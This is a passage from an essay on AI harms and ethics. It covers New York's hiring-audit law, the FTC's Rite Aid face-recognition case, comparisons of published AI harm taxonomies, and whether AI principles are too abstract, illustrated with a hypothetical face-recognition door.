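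The department has changed a good deal since. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has a larger budget and staff and a new research division, and his early concerns include algorithmic decisions, prices and subscriptions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. In May, a council member proposed a separate AI complaints office within the department, but it would only recommend enforcement.

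Disclosure was still useful in New York. The students and the state auditors could count missing or faulty audits only because the law required employers to publish their audits. But the threat of half a million dollars a year in penalties evidently did not sway employers who had no reason to think anybody was checking.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that legislators removed a requirement, included in an earlier version, for employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision. Rejected applicants will therefore learn which tool an employer used and whom to contact, but not why the employer turned them down. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they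 have published anything.

### Rite Aid and the regulator that came late

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Unlike in New York, there was a regulator with real powers, but shoppers had no information to bring to it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, said in a December 2023 complaint that Rite Aid had built a database of tens of thousands of people it suspected of crimes or other trouble, often using poor camera images. When the software matched a customer, staff might follow, search or publicly accuse the person, or call the police. The software produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it generated more than 900 alerts for the same person in over 130 shops across the country. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

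Much of the FTC's case was that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it and did not keep track of false matches. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid also discouraged staff from telling customers about the system, so customers whom guards followed round the shop had no way of knowing why. The FTC considered this an unfair practice under a general consumer law that long predates face recognition.

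The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it used such a system again, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database and reply in writing to their complaints. In effect, the FTC ordered the company to create the forum its customers had lacked. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the system had been a pilot in a limited number of shops.

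The order came 11 years after Rite Aid began using the cameras and three years after it switched the system off in 2020, when Reuters presented it with the results of an investigation. The journalists, who could impose no penalty except publicity, therefore ended the practice before the regulator did. The order's longer-term value is hard to judge because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, and the complaints procedure was never properly tested.

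A later FTC case was against a vendor, IntelliVision, which sold face-recognition software for home security systems and smart-home panels and advertised it as free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC said that the company had no evidence for this claim and had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. The FTC's order forbids the company to make such claims without proper testing. Because the case depended on the advertising, it would not help residents whose vendor, like Rite Aid's, had avoided making promises.

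## How do the lists of harms compare?

Published harm frameworks differ a good deal, even though harms ought to be easier to agree on than principles, since people usually know when something has hurt them. One framework sorts harms into five types and another into 66, and environmental damage appears on only some lists. Much of this variation comes from their source material, which might be academic papers, news reports, ethical theories or ordinary people's complaints.

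### Where the entries come from

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) bases its list on 172 published sources, which the team found by searching a computing database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and following up references. Two researchers read each source in full and noted how it described harm, and the team then merged similar descriptions into five types. Three are the allocative, quality-of-service and representational harms that groups suffer from discrimination. The others are interpersonal harms, such as stalking or loss of privacy, and harms to society, such as misinformation or pollution. The five types contain 20 subtypes. The team kept the number of main types small with designers who know little about harm in mind.

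Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled other people's lists in *The AI Risk Repository* to clear up confusion over words, since "privacy" can refer to a program leaking its training data in one list and to government surveillance in another. Their database, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is now in its fourth version. An account published in March 2026 lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. About 200 of the risks came from nine frameworks added in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The database is intended for companies, regulators, auditors and researchers.

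Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, thought such lists served officials and specialists better than the public, who often cannot name what has happened to them and so do not report it. More than 25 volunteers used a draft list to label incidents from AIAAIC, and reworded the list where their labels disagreed. AIAAIC is a public collection of over 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and other automated systems, drawn mostly from media, research and legal reports. The final list has nine categories, including autonomy, psychological harm, and societal and cultural harm, with 69 subcategories. Abercrombie and colleagues hope that campaigners, teachers, journalists and members of the public will use it, as well as product teams.

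*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, a list of harms that starts from ethical theory. It has at least 66 types of harm (the printed table has 67) in eleven categories. Six categories concern individual people, and five concern everything else, such as ecosystems, companies and power supplies. Khan and Prithula scored how directly each of eleven ethical theories condemns each category of harm, up to a maximum of 3. Physical or medical harm averaged 2.91, while digital and technological harm, which includes surveillance, averaged only 1.64. These averages look more exact than they are, because each theory's position is reduced to a single digit. Khan and Prithula illustrate the list with a university that grades essays by AI and a national education regulator.

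The newest list, from October 2026, comes from complaints on the discussion site Reddit. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and had a language model pick out the 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. The model then summarised these posts, extracted recurring topics and arranged them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The researchers left out comments because they had only some of them. They checked 50 of the selected posts and agreed with the model on 35, an error rate they accepted because they would rather include irrelevant posts than miss a new kind of harm. The analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, so a product team could repeat it every few months.

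### What the lists record

| List | Who or what suffers | Causes or effects | Overlap between categories | Likelihood or severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Persons, groups, society, environment | Effects | Frequent: about 80% of the sources described more than one type | Neither |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Persons, groups, organisations, society, environment | Effects | Testers' disagreements led to clearer definitions | Neither is among the stated aims |
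| Slattery and colleagues | Persons, groups, society, environment, possibly AI systems | Both, in two separate classifications | Domains overlap | Neither |
| Khan and Prithula | Persons (including the dead), groups, organisations, society, environment, infrastructure, software | Effects | None intended, some in practice | Severity, through irreversibility and duration |
| Rowe and colleagues | Mostly persons | Both, within each definition | One post can have several labels | Severity as the writer seems to see it |

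Slattery and colleagues' second classification is the most ambitious treatment of causes. It records whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. These figures describe how the 74 documents present risks, so they don't show who is at fault. If the door refuses a member of group B, a reviewer would probably attribute the refusal to the AI system, although an engineer set the cutoff and the landlord accepted it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from people and systems together.

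Khan and Prithula intended their categories not to overlap, but some do. If a landlord tells the neighbours who comes home at dawn, this fits both the entry for surveillance and privacy and the entry for loss of social privacy, which is in a different category. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, since one event can hurt someone in several ways. It is a problem mainly when somebody adds up the entries, because the same event then counts twice.

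Severity matters more for practical decisions. A list that ignores it gives one line each to a resident who waits an extra minute and a resident whom a stalker follows home. Khan and Prithula rank their categories by how hard the damage is to undo, from environmental harm at the top to financial harm at the bottom. The idea is good, but the duration columns in the published table seem to be misaligned with the rest, since the note beside physical infrastructure is about data breaches. Ranking whole categories is also crude, because physical harm includes both bruises and deaths.

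Rowe and colleagues recorded how serious each writer seemed to think the harm was, which is useful but depends on how dramatically people write. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains Slattery and colleagues' database, assesses severity separately. It has surveyed experts on which risks would do the worst damage, and it runs a tracker that grades reported incidents by severity. None of the five lists includes estimates of how likely a harm is.

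### The door on two lists

Shelby and colleagues wrote their list for designers, and Slattery and colleagues suggest their 24 subdomains as a checklist for organisations' design reviews. A reviewer who checked the door against both lists would get rather different results.

| At the door | Entry in Shelby and colleagues | Entry in Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses members of B four times as often | Quality-of-service harm | Unequal performance across groups |
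| A stranger gets hold of the entry log | Privacy violation | Compromise of privacy |
| The cameras and servers use electricity | Environmental harm | Environmental harm |
| A former partner who still has access to the system locks a resident out | Technology-facilitated violence | No close match |
| Residents feel watched, although nobody misuses the log | Privacy violation | No close match |
| A resident slips on ice while waiting | Diminished health and well-being | Only the fault, under lack of robustness |
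| The server fails and shuts out all 1,000 residents | No close match | Lack of robustness |
| A printed photograph would fool the camera, but nobody has tried it | No close match | Security vulnerabilities |
| The caretaker trusts the screen over a resident he has known for years | No close match | Overreliance |
| Nobody can explain a particular refusal | No close match | Lack of transparency |

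Shelby and colleagues define harm as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system, so nearly all their entries describe something that happens to a person, which better shows what life with the system is like. Their example of technology-facilitated violence is a woman who had broken up with a controlling boyfriend, who had begun to turn up wherever she went. Her car's air conditioning turned off for no apparent reason, and she found that somebody else was connected to the car's app. Anyone who installs a door with remote access should think about that case, but a reviewer with only the MIT list might not, because its closest entry is about fraud, scams and manipulation.

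Slattery and colleagues list risks, including faults that have not yet hurt anyone, so their list is better for inspecting equipment. It also covers failures that affect everyone alike, such as a dead server, whereas Shelby and colleagues' quality-of-service harm covers only differences between groups.

### Matching harms to the three principles

| Kind of harm | Principle that targets it | Where the match is weak |
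|---|---|---|
| A protected group loses opportunities, gets worse service or suffers demeaning treatment | Non-discrimination | It does not cover the same loss when everyone suffers it equally |
| Someone watches, exposes or draws conclusions about a person | Privacy | A breach may leave nobody worse off |
| Nobody explains, reviews or repairs a mistake | Accountability | The damage usually comes from the original mistake |
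| Physical injury | None of the three | Longer lists of principles cover it under safety |
| Environmental damage | None of the three | Some longer lists have a principle on sustainability |
| Loss of skill | None of the three | The closest principle is human autonomy |

Non-discrimination and privacy have direct counterparts on every list whose entries are all known here, but they get very different amounts of space. Eleven of Shelby and colleagues' 20 subtypes belong to the three discriminatory harms, and one is about privacy. In Slattery and colleagues' list, two of the 24 subdomains are about discrimination and one is about privacy, while perhaps four more overlap with one of the three principles. A design review based on the first list will therefore be mostly about discrimination, while one based on the second will mostly cover other topics. HARM66+ puts the entry that names discrimination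 under financial or occupational harm, which fits poorly when a door keeps a resident out of her own flat.

Accountability has almost no counterpart in the lists of harms. Slattery and colleagues mention it in their entry on lack of transparency, because people cannot hold anyone to account for a decision they cannot examine. HARM66+ has an entry for failures of due process. The closest match is one of the 12 categories in Rowe and colleagues' list, which covers arbitrary decisions by platforms and the lack of any remedy. Its subcategories include wrongful account bans and the absence of a human to appeal to. It makes sense that this harm shows up most clearly in complaints, since people who get only automated replies notice the problem, whereas a researcher who sorts papers by what a system does to people could easily overlook it.

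Some harms fall outside all three principles. A door that jams during a fire can injure people of every group, and the injury has nothing to do with their data. The cameras need electricity and eventually become waste. If the caretaker used to know most of the residents by sight, he may lose that skill after relying on the software for two years, and then he will not be much help when the server fails.

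These harms can still be discriminatory. Group B is a fifth of the residents but receives half of the wrongful refusals, so about half of the falls on the icy step would probably happen to its members. If the vendor cut B's rate of wrongful refusals to 1%, the daily total would fall from 64 to 40. Each of those 40 would still leave someone standing on the ice, and a landlord who considered only non-discrimination would have no reason to grit the step.

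### Worse off than what?

The harm lists mostly don't define harm. Under the most common philosophical account, the counterfactual one, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. This fits most ordinary cases, and courts use a similar comparison when they calculate compensation.

Whether the new door has harmed residents depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the building used to have a keypad that failed 5% of the time, which shut each resident out about 73 times a year. The new door shuts out a member of A about 15 times a year and a member of B about 58 times. It has left both groups better off than they were with the keypad, but it has harmed both compared with an ordinary key that always works. The landlord will prefer the comparison with the keypad, and a residents' committee will prefer the comparison with the key.

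Members of B would complain that the door works better for their neighbours, and neither comparison captures this. Non-discrimination compares people with each other, while the counterfactual account compares a person's life with how it would otherwise have gone. A harm framework that includes quality-of-service harm in effect adds a second kind of comparison. This is sensible, but "harm" then no longer has a single meaning in the list.

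The counterfactual account also has trouble when two things go wrong at once. Suppose the software wrongly refuses a resident on a night when the motor that draws back the bolt has burnt out. If either had worked, the other would still have kept her out. Taken separately, neither failure left her worse off, yet she spends the night outside. The vendor and the company that maintains the motor could each use this argument to deny having harmed her.

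One answer is to judge the two failures together. Another is to drop the comparison and say that an event harms people if it puts them in a bad state, such as cold or pain. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has defended a view of this kind. It works well for the burnt-out motor, but as a complete definition it would have trouble counting a theft from a millionaire as a harm, because the millionaire is still comfortable afterwards.

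### Wrongs that harm nobody

Suppose the caretaker watches one resident on the door camera every evening for a year. He tells nobody, she never finds out, and her life goes exactly as it would have otherwise. He has not harmed her on the counterfactual account, nor by Shelby and colleagues' definition, since she experienced nothing. (Their entry on privacy is broader than their definition, because it also mentions collecting data without consent.) Almost everyone would still say he treated her badly.

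One response is that he wronged her without harming her, because he violated her right not to be watched. In their survey of ethical theories, Khan and Prithula describe rights-based ethics as condemning any violation of a right, whether or not somebody can put it right, and duty-based ethics as judging the act rather than its consequences.

Another response is that she was harmed without knowing it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back has suffered a misfortune, even if they are polite to his face and he never finds out. On this view, part of a good life is that certain things are actually true, such as that nobody is spying on you.

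Nagel's view is plausible, but it makes harm very hard to detect, because neither the victim nor an investigator may ever find a sign of it. When checking a system, it is probably more useful to call the secret watching a wrong and keep "harm" for damage that leaves some trace. Under that definition, a reviewer who used only a harm framework would have no grounds to object to the caretaker, so the framework needs a separate privacy principle.

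### Harms that only add up across many people

If each wrongful refusal delays someone by a minute, the door wastes 64 minutes a day, or about 389 hours a year. That is about 15 minutes a year for each member of A and just under an hour for each member of B. Hardly anyone would complain about losing so little time, but a landlord who took all 389 hours from one tenant would expect to be sued.

The case is harder when no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Suppose every block of flats in a city kept an entry log and sold it to the same data broker, who could then follow most residents around the city. If one landlord stopped selling, the broker could still follow them almost as well. Each landlord could therefore say, more or less truthfully, that selling his log leaves nobody noticeably worse off.

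The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases each victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This seems the right way to think about the logs. The reviewer would then ask what would happen if every landlord installed a door like this one, instead of what this door does.

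Harm lists are not well suited to that question because reviewers usually apply them to one system at a time. Khan and Prithula call the problem "scalability", but they treat it as a factor that affects other harms and do not list it among the 66 harms. Shelby and colleagues observe that harms to society often build up indirectly and need not come from a single incident. Slattery and colleagues say that their database could not capture how risks interact.

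### Can a list be complete?

Abercrombie and colleagues quote the United Nations' advisory board on AI, which called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". They accept that the task is difficult but think a clear list is still necessary. The evidence so far supports the board's doubt that a list can be complete. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered on average eight of the 24 subdomains in their combined list, and the most thorough covered 20. Slattery and colleagues also could not place 219 of the 1,725 entries they collected in any domain, because the descriptions were too vague or did not describe a risk.

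Khan and Prithula removed each of their categories in turn and found that some morally important harm could then no longer be expressed. This shows at most that each category is needed, not that the list is complete. They also checked the list against AIAAIC's incidents and 16 major works of science fiction. Those checks come closer to testing completeness, though very broad categories will fit almost any incident.

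Rowe and colleagues compared their list with the 24 subdomains directly. Two researchers judged each subdomain separately and settled their few disagreements by discussion.

| Coverage in the Reddit list | MIT subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | Unfair discrimination, compromise of privacy, fraud and scams |
| Partial | 8 | Governance failure, lack of transparency, loss of human autonomy |
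| None | 3 | Concentration of power, environmental harm, the welfare of AI systems |

The three missing subjects came up on Reddit, but in too few posts for a subcategory. More than 70% of the posts described a harm to the writer, and people rarely experience the concentration of power as a personal harm. The small number of posts therefore doesn't show that the missing harms are minor.

The Reddit list also includes harms that the MIT list lacks. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. Other posts came from delivery drivers whose pay depended on software they could not predict, and from staff who had to correct the output of AI tools that their managers had bought too early. The Reddit list splits privacy, a single subdomain in the MIT list, into four categories: leaks of personal data, leaks of business secrets,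 the use of people's data for training without consent, and surveillance. The surveillance category includes complaints about smart-home devices. One person wrote that their device had "got a lot creepier" because it had begun to comment on emotions in their voice.

The categories partly reflect what Reddit users complained about that year. The largest by far was user frustration, which applied to 45% of the posts. Many of those posts described ordinary annoyances such as awkward software. Counting these as harms helps a company that wants to improve its product, but it makes the definition of "harm" rather loose.

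### Who gets to name the harms

The people who compile a list influence what counts as harm. Shelby and colleagues drew mostly on academic papers, and they say that their sources lack work by community campaigners and that Western views predominate. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Eight of the eleven researchers who produced Shelby and colleagues' list worked at Google, as did all five who produced the Reddit list, one of them as a student researcher. This is a reason to want lists from elsewhere, but it does not make these lists unreliable. Shelby and colleagues include entries on labour exploitation and pollution, which reflect poorly on large technology companies.

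Counting complaints can also hide harms. Rowe and colleagues ranked about 43,000 topics by number of posts and kept the 20,000 most common. Suppose residents of the block wrote one post for every wrongful refusal. A program that counted posts by topic would show many complaints about the door but no sign of discrimination. A single post from a woman whose former partner was using the entry log to follow her might fall below the cutoff.

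Members of the public also overlook problems they cannot see. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) presented 960 people in the United States with scenarios in which a fictional chatbot failed. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in the chatbot's answers, such as false statements, but often unaware of failures that came from earlier decisions, such as how the developers had collected their data. Residents of the block would likewise know that the door had not opened for them, but not that the vendor had too few photographs of people like them.

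Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) warn in *ECHO* that relying on experts may narrow the range of harms considered, because experts have biases of their own and can miss everyday consequences. With a door camera, an engineer might think of a hacker but not of a resident who stops inviting her brother because the camera makes him nervous. Asking both experts and residents seems better, though it takes longer and somebody still has to decide which answers go on the list.

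### The case for naming harms anyway

Defenders of harm lists argue that designers are more likely to look for harms that have names. Without a list, a team considers only the harms its members think of, and even experienced developers may overlook some. Kiden and colleagues want researchers to name specific harms instead of speaking vaguely of bias. They argue that the way people talk about harms affects whether those harms continue, so precise names can help reduce them.

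Khan and Prithula illustrate this with a university that grades essays with AI. The university would normally check data quality, bias and security. If it used HARM66+, it would also have to consider students' stress at judgements they cannot understand, their loss of control over their education, and whether employers would still trust the degree. Khan and Prithula did not test whether a real university would otherwise have missed these harms.

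Tantalaki and colleagues come closer to a test. They wrote short scenarios about biased software in hiring and in the diagnosis of disease, such as software trained on data that represented some groups poorly. They then asked members of the public and a language model which of Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm they would expect. The answers varied with the type of bias, the setting, and the role of the person affected, which suggests that the categories helped people make distinctions rather than choose every category. But the study measured which harms seemed plausible to people, so it cannot show which harms would occur or whether a designer would do anything about them.

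A list can also limit what people look for. Shelby and colleagues warn that theirs may hinder designers' imagination and divert attention from harms that are not on it. They say it is a mistake to treat the list as final, or to use it only to calculate a system's overall harm. One way to reduce this danger is to consult the list late. A landlord could first ask residents in both groups, the caretaker and a few regular visitors what might go wrong with the door, and only then check the list for harms they had missed.

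## Are the principles too abstract to guide design?

Reading every list of principles would not tell a vendor where to set the door's cutoff. Critics consider this problem typical. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls the principles meaningless, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that agreement on them hides deep disagreement. Mittelstadt does not reject principles altogether, since he had published nine of his own for health devices two years earlier.

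Critics mean different things when they call the principles too abstract. Some say the same wording allows opposite designs, others say the principles conflict with each other, and others say technology companies lack the institutions that make principles work elsewhere.

### Opposite designs that are all "fair"

Suppose the landlord asks three vendors to replace the door's software, and his policy says only that the door must be fair.

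| Design | Wrongful refusals, A | Wrongful refusals, B | Why the vendor calls it fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody | 1% | 4% | Everybody takes the same test |
| A looser cutoff for group B | 1% | 1% | Both groups get the same result |
| One cutoff, plus a key for every resident | 1% | 4% | Nobody loses access to their home |

The second vendor can say that the first leaves members of B standing outside, and the first can reply that the second judges people by their ethnic origin. The policy cannot settle the argument, because each vendor uses an ordinary meaning of "fair".

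In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested concepts" for ideas, such as democracy and social justice, whose proper meaning people dispute sincerely and without end. Mittelstadt counts fairness and dignity among them. He infers that a shared list of principles is a compromise on wording, and that the disagreement returns as soon as somebody tries to build something. The borders between principles are also unclear. *Ethics by Configuration* had trouble separating fairness, accountability and human-centred values when sorting instructions to coding agents, so it assigned each statement to the most specific principle that fitted.

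Vague words still have clear cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. People can argue about whether it covers bicycles or roller skates, but it plainly covers cars. In the same way, all three vendors would have to call it unfair if the door locked members of B out after ten at night. The principle rules out some designs, even though it gives no basis for choosing between the three in the table.

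*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) goes further and argues that vagueness can be useful. Some measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, as with the energy supplier's fraud detector, and different settings call for different choices. A framework that defined fairness as one of those measures would give bad advice in some settings. Lundgren would leave the term undefined but require developers to choose a measure, apply it and tell people which one they chose, so that customers could decide whether they wanted the product.

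He admits that this works less well when the products on sale are similar. It hardly works for a tenant, who did not buy the door and cannot avoid it without moving. A published choice helps her only if someone who can overrule the landlord reads it.

### Agreement on words

In a 2026 paper, Raphael Max argues that people mistake agreement on labels such as "fairness" and "privacy" for agreement on content. Max proposes a stricter standard, under which a useful principle must make clear what would satisfy it and what would breach it, and must allow for the fact that not all values can be maximized at once.

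A landlord's promise to "respect residents' privacy" fails Max's standard. A promise to delete each log entry after 30 days meets it, because an inspector who finds an older entry has found a breach. But a landlord could keep that promise and still read the log every evening to see who has brought a guest home. Residents would need the vaguer principle to explain what he was doing wrong. Max's standard is therefore a good reason to add precise rules to the principles, but not to drop the principles.

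Few frameworks would meet the standard in full. Lundgren's main example of a good one is the SHERPA project's guidelines, which he helped to write. They have seven principles, with more than 70 requirements under them. One requirement is that developers balance how well a system performs against how well people can understand it. The guidelines suggest that performance may matter more in healthcare and explanation more in policing. That helps, but the balance only has to be "appropriate", so two teams could make opposite choices and both claim to have complied.

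Max also argues that principles rest on unstated assumptions about money, measurement and how people will behave. Suppose the landlord's policy says that a caretaker will answer the bell within two minutes at any hour. This assumes that the landlord pays for night staff. If he doesn't, the policy is worse than having none, because residents may have relied on it and handed in their keys.

### Fairness testing against data minimisation

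Even clear principles can conflict. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, describes the difficulty of knowing which principle takes precedence. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports critics' complaint that frameworks ask for both transparency and privacy without explaining how to provide both. *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (Petersen, 2021) asks what decision-makers should do when accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency conflict, for example in software that advises on criminal sentences.

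To apply a looser cutoff to members of B, the second vendor's software needs a record of which of the 1,000 residents belong to B, and that record has to be kept for as long as they live there. The design would serve non-discrimination by reducing B's wrongful refusals from 32 a day to 8. But it conflicts with data minimisation, because the landlord would be keeping a register of his tenants' ethnic origin.

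The landlord could not avoid this by deleting the group labels and storing only each resident's cutoff. There are only two cutoffs, so anyone who saw that a resident had the looser one would know she belonged to B.

Finding the gap takes much less data than closing it in this way. Suppose half the residents, 400 from A and 100 from B, hand in an anonymous slip after one week, giving their group and the number of times the door wrongly refused them. Each group would report about 112 refusals, an average of 0.28 per member of A and 1.12 per member of B. Some residents will forget or exaggerate, but a fourfold difference would probably still show. The landlord could move the lamp, collect slips again and check whether the gap had closed, without recording any names.

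The vendor may need more than this to work out why the software fails on particular faces. If so, a tester could follow the entries of 50 volunteers from each group for ten days. Each group would make 2,000 attempts, and the door would wrongly refuse about 20 of group A's and 80 of group B's. The tester would need a list of the 100 volunteers' names and groups for those ten days.

### What EU law now allows

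The GDPR generally forbids the use of data about ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers (makers) of high-risk systems, such as many hiring tools, who needed such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and "deployers", the organisations that use a system. The landlord is a deployer, so Article 4a applies to him whether or not the door counts as high-risk.

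He may use the data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January, the National Law Review reported. He must also meet six conditions, and the GDPR's other rules still apply.

| Condition in Article 4a | Ten-day test with 100 volunteers | Permanent separate cutoffs |
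|---|---|---|
| Other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not do the job | Met if the anonymous slips left the cause unclear | Doubtful if better training pictures would close the gap |
| Technical limits on re-use, and strong security, including codes in place of names | Easy for one short list | Harder, because the door uses the data at every entry |
| Strict control and records of who has access | One tester | Everyone who maintains the system |
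| No other party receives or sees the data | Possible if the landlord runs the test himself | Doubtful if the vendor hosts the software |
| Deletion once the bias is gone or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | After ten days | Not while the door is in use |
| A written record of why the data were necessary | Possible | Possible |

On a plain reading, the test can meet all six conditions, but the permanent cutoffs would probably fail at least one. If the two groups were men and women, Article 4a would not apply, because the GDPR does not treat sex as a special category of data. The ordinary data minimisation rule would still apply.

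The law therefore handles the conflict without ranking the two principles. The critics are right that the lists contain no ranking, but a fixed one would have worked badly, and the critics would probably not like it. Always putting privacy first would prevent anyone from asking volunteers for their ethnic origin, even for ten days, while always putting non-discrimination first would let the landlord keep a permanent register to remove a gap of a tenth of a percentage point.

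A more serious problem is that the landlord may test for bias but does not have to. Article 4a explicitly states that it creates no such duty for deployers or for makers of systems that are not high-risk. A landlord who does not want to know B's refusal rate can even give privacy as his reason for not testing. Makers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but for many of them this duty now starts on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

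### How medical ethics handles conflicts

Defenders reply that principles were never meant to be a decision procedure. In the medical ethics of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, each of the four principles is binding unless another outweighs it in a particular case. Their textbook offers two ways to get from principles to a decision.

One is specification, which they took from the philosopher Henry Richardson. In a 1990 article he proposed dealing with conflicts by adding detail to a norm, such as who must do something, to whom, when and by what means. "Respect patients' autonomy" might become "follow the written instructions that a patient gave while competent". For the door, "collect no more personal data than the purpose needs" could become "nobody records a resident's ethnic origin, except that of volunteers in a test of refusal rates, and the tester deletes the list after ten days".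 The narrower rule is still about privacy, but it no longer prevents checks for discrimination.

The other is balancing, which means weighing the principles against each other when no specification settles the matter. This could easily become a way to justify what one already prefers, so Beauchamp and Childress attach conditions. Whoever overrides a principle needs good reasons, a realistic chance of achieving the aim and no better alternative. They must also infringe the principle as little as possible, limit the bad effects and treat everyone affected impartially. Permanent separate cutoffs fail the third condition if a better lamp would solve the problem. Article 4a has much the same structure, since it requires strict necessity and early deletion.

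The philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked this approach in 1990, in the article that named it "principlism". They argued that a principle such as justice is a chapter heading that reminds people of a subject worth thinking about but, unlike the rule "do not deceive", does not tell them what to do. They also objected that the four principles came from different moral theories and that nothing connected them when they conflicted. They preferred a single system of moral rules with a public procedure for justifying exceptions.

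This is a fair description of a bare list of principles, and most lists for smart technology are bare. It is less fair to a specified principle, since the rule about volunteers sets out exactly what a tester must do. Clouser and Gert's remaining objection is that people can specify the same principle in opposite ways. The first vendor takes fairness to mean "one cutoff for everybody" and the second takes it to mean "equal refusal rates". Beauchamp and Childress would ask which version fits better with people's other considered judgements, and reasonable people may answer differently. A system of rules has the same problem, though, because people also disagree about exceptions, as Gert accepted.

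### What medicine has and technology lacks

Hospitals can function despite such disagreements because someone there is responsible for settling them. Mittelstadt objects that AI has nothing similar. He lists four things that support principles in medicine.

The first is a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A software company's main legal duty is to its shareholders. In the case of the door, the vendor has to please the landlord, and the people who might be shut out are not its customers.

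Medicine also has a long professional history, in which doctors have revised their idea of good conduct many times, often after a scandal. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and respect for patients' own choices came much later. Software developers, by contrast, come from many backgrounds, mostly work without a licence, and may never see the people their decisions affect.

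Medicine also has proven methods of putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, professional boards and licensing bodies turn them into policies and test those policies on difficult cases, so doctors seldom discuss the principles themselves at the bedside and rely more on policies and earlier cases. Mittelstadt adds that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the specific rules people derive from it, because every step involves a contestable choice. Nearly everybody supports fairness, but the landlord would still have to defend a rule that B's refusal rate may be 2%.

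Finally, patients can sue for malpractice, and a doctor can lose the right to practise. When Mittelstadt wrote, AI developers faced few comparable sanctions outside data protection law.

This fourth gap has narrowed most since 2019, with the AI Act and the rules on hiring tools, though in New York a law existed for years before anyone enforced it seriously. The other gaps remain, but they differ between kinds of smart technology. The maker of a fall detector has a user who resembles a patient, and both want the wearer to be safe, whereas the maker of a door camera for landlords has no such user.

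Medicine's history also weakens the contrast. American doctors had shared aims and a code of ethics throughout the Tuskegee study, but these did not protect the men in it. The Belmont principles were a response to that failure, so principles can come before good institutions and help to create them. Mittelstadt could accept this, since he argues that principles *alone* are not enough. He recommends adding measures such as independent audits, case studies from inside companies and licences for developers of high-risk systems. He would also direct ethical scrutiny at companies and their business models, since developers can do little that their employers do not allow.

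### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

Munn draws a harsher conclusion from similar evidence. He calls the principles meaningless, mostly because their wording is contested. One of his examples is the principle in the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian list, that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. He observes that AI helps some people communicate and do business, while its carbon emissions harm other creatures. He adds that a company can define "justice" to suit a product it has already designed, so it does not need to search for a convenient framework.

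By "isolated" he means that the companies and universities around AI development largely ignore ethics. He cites a survey of more than 200 women with long careers in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and a review of 12 Australian computing curricula that covered professional conduct but not the good of society. He argues that a code for a single product will not change a company like that. He may well be right, but his evidence covers how companies treat staff and what courses contain, and does not show how much worse the companies' products are as a result.

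Munn calls the principles "toothless" because nothing happens to those who ignore them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council that would check its projects against its AI principles but could not stop any project. Google dissolved the council within two weeks, after protests over its membership. Munn also thinks companies like ethics partly because it delays regulation.

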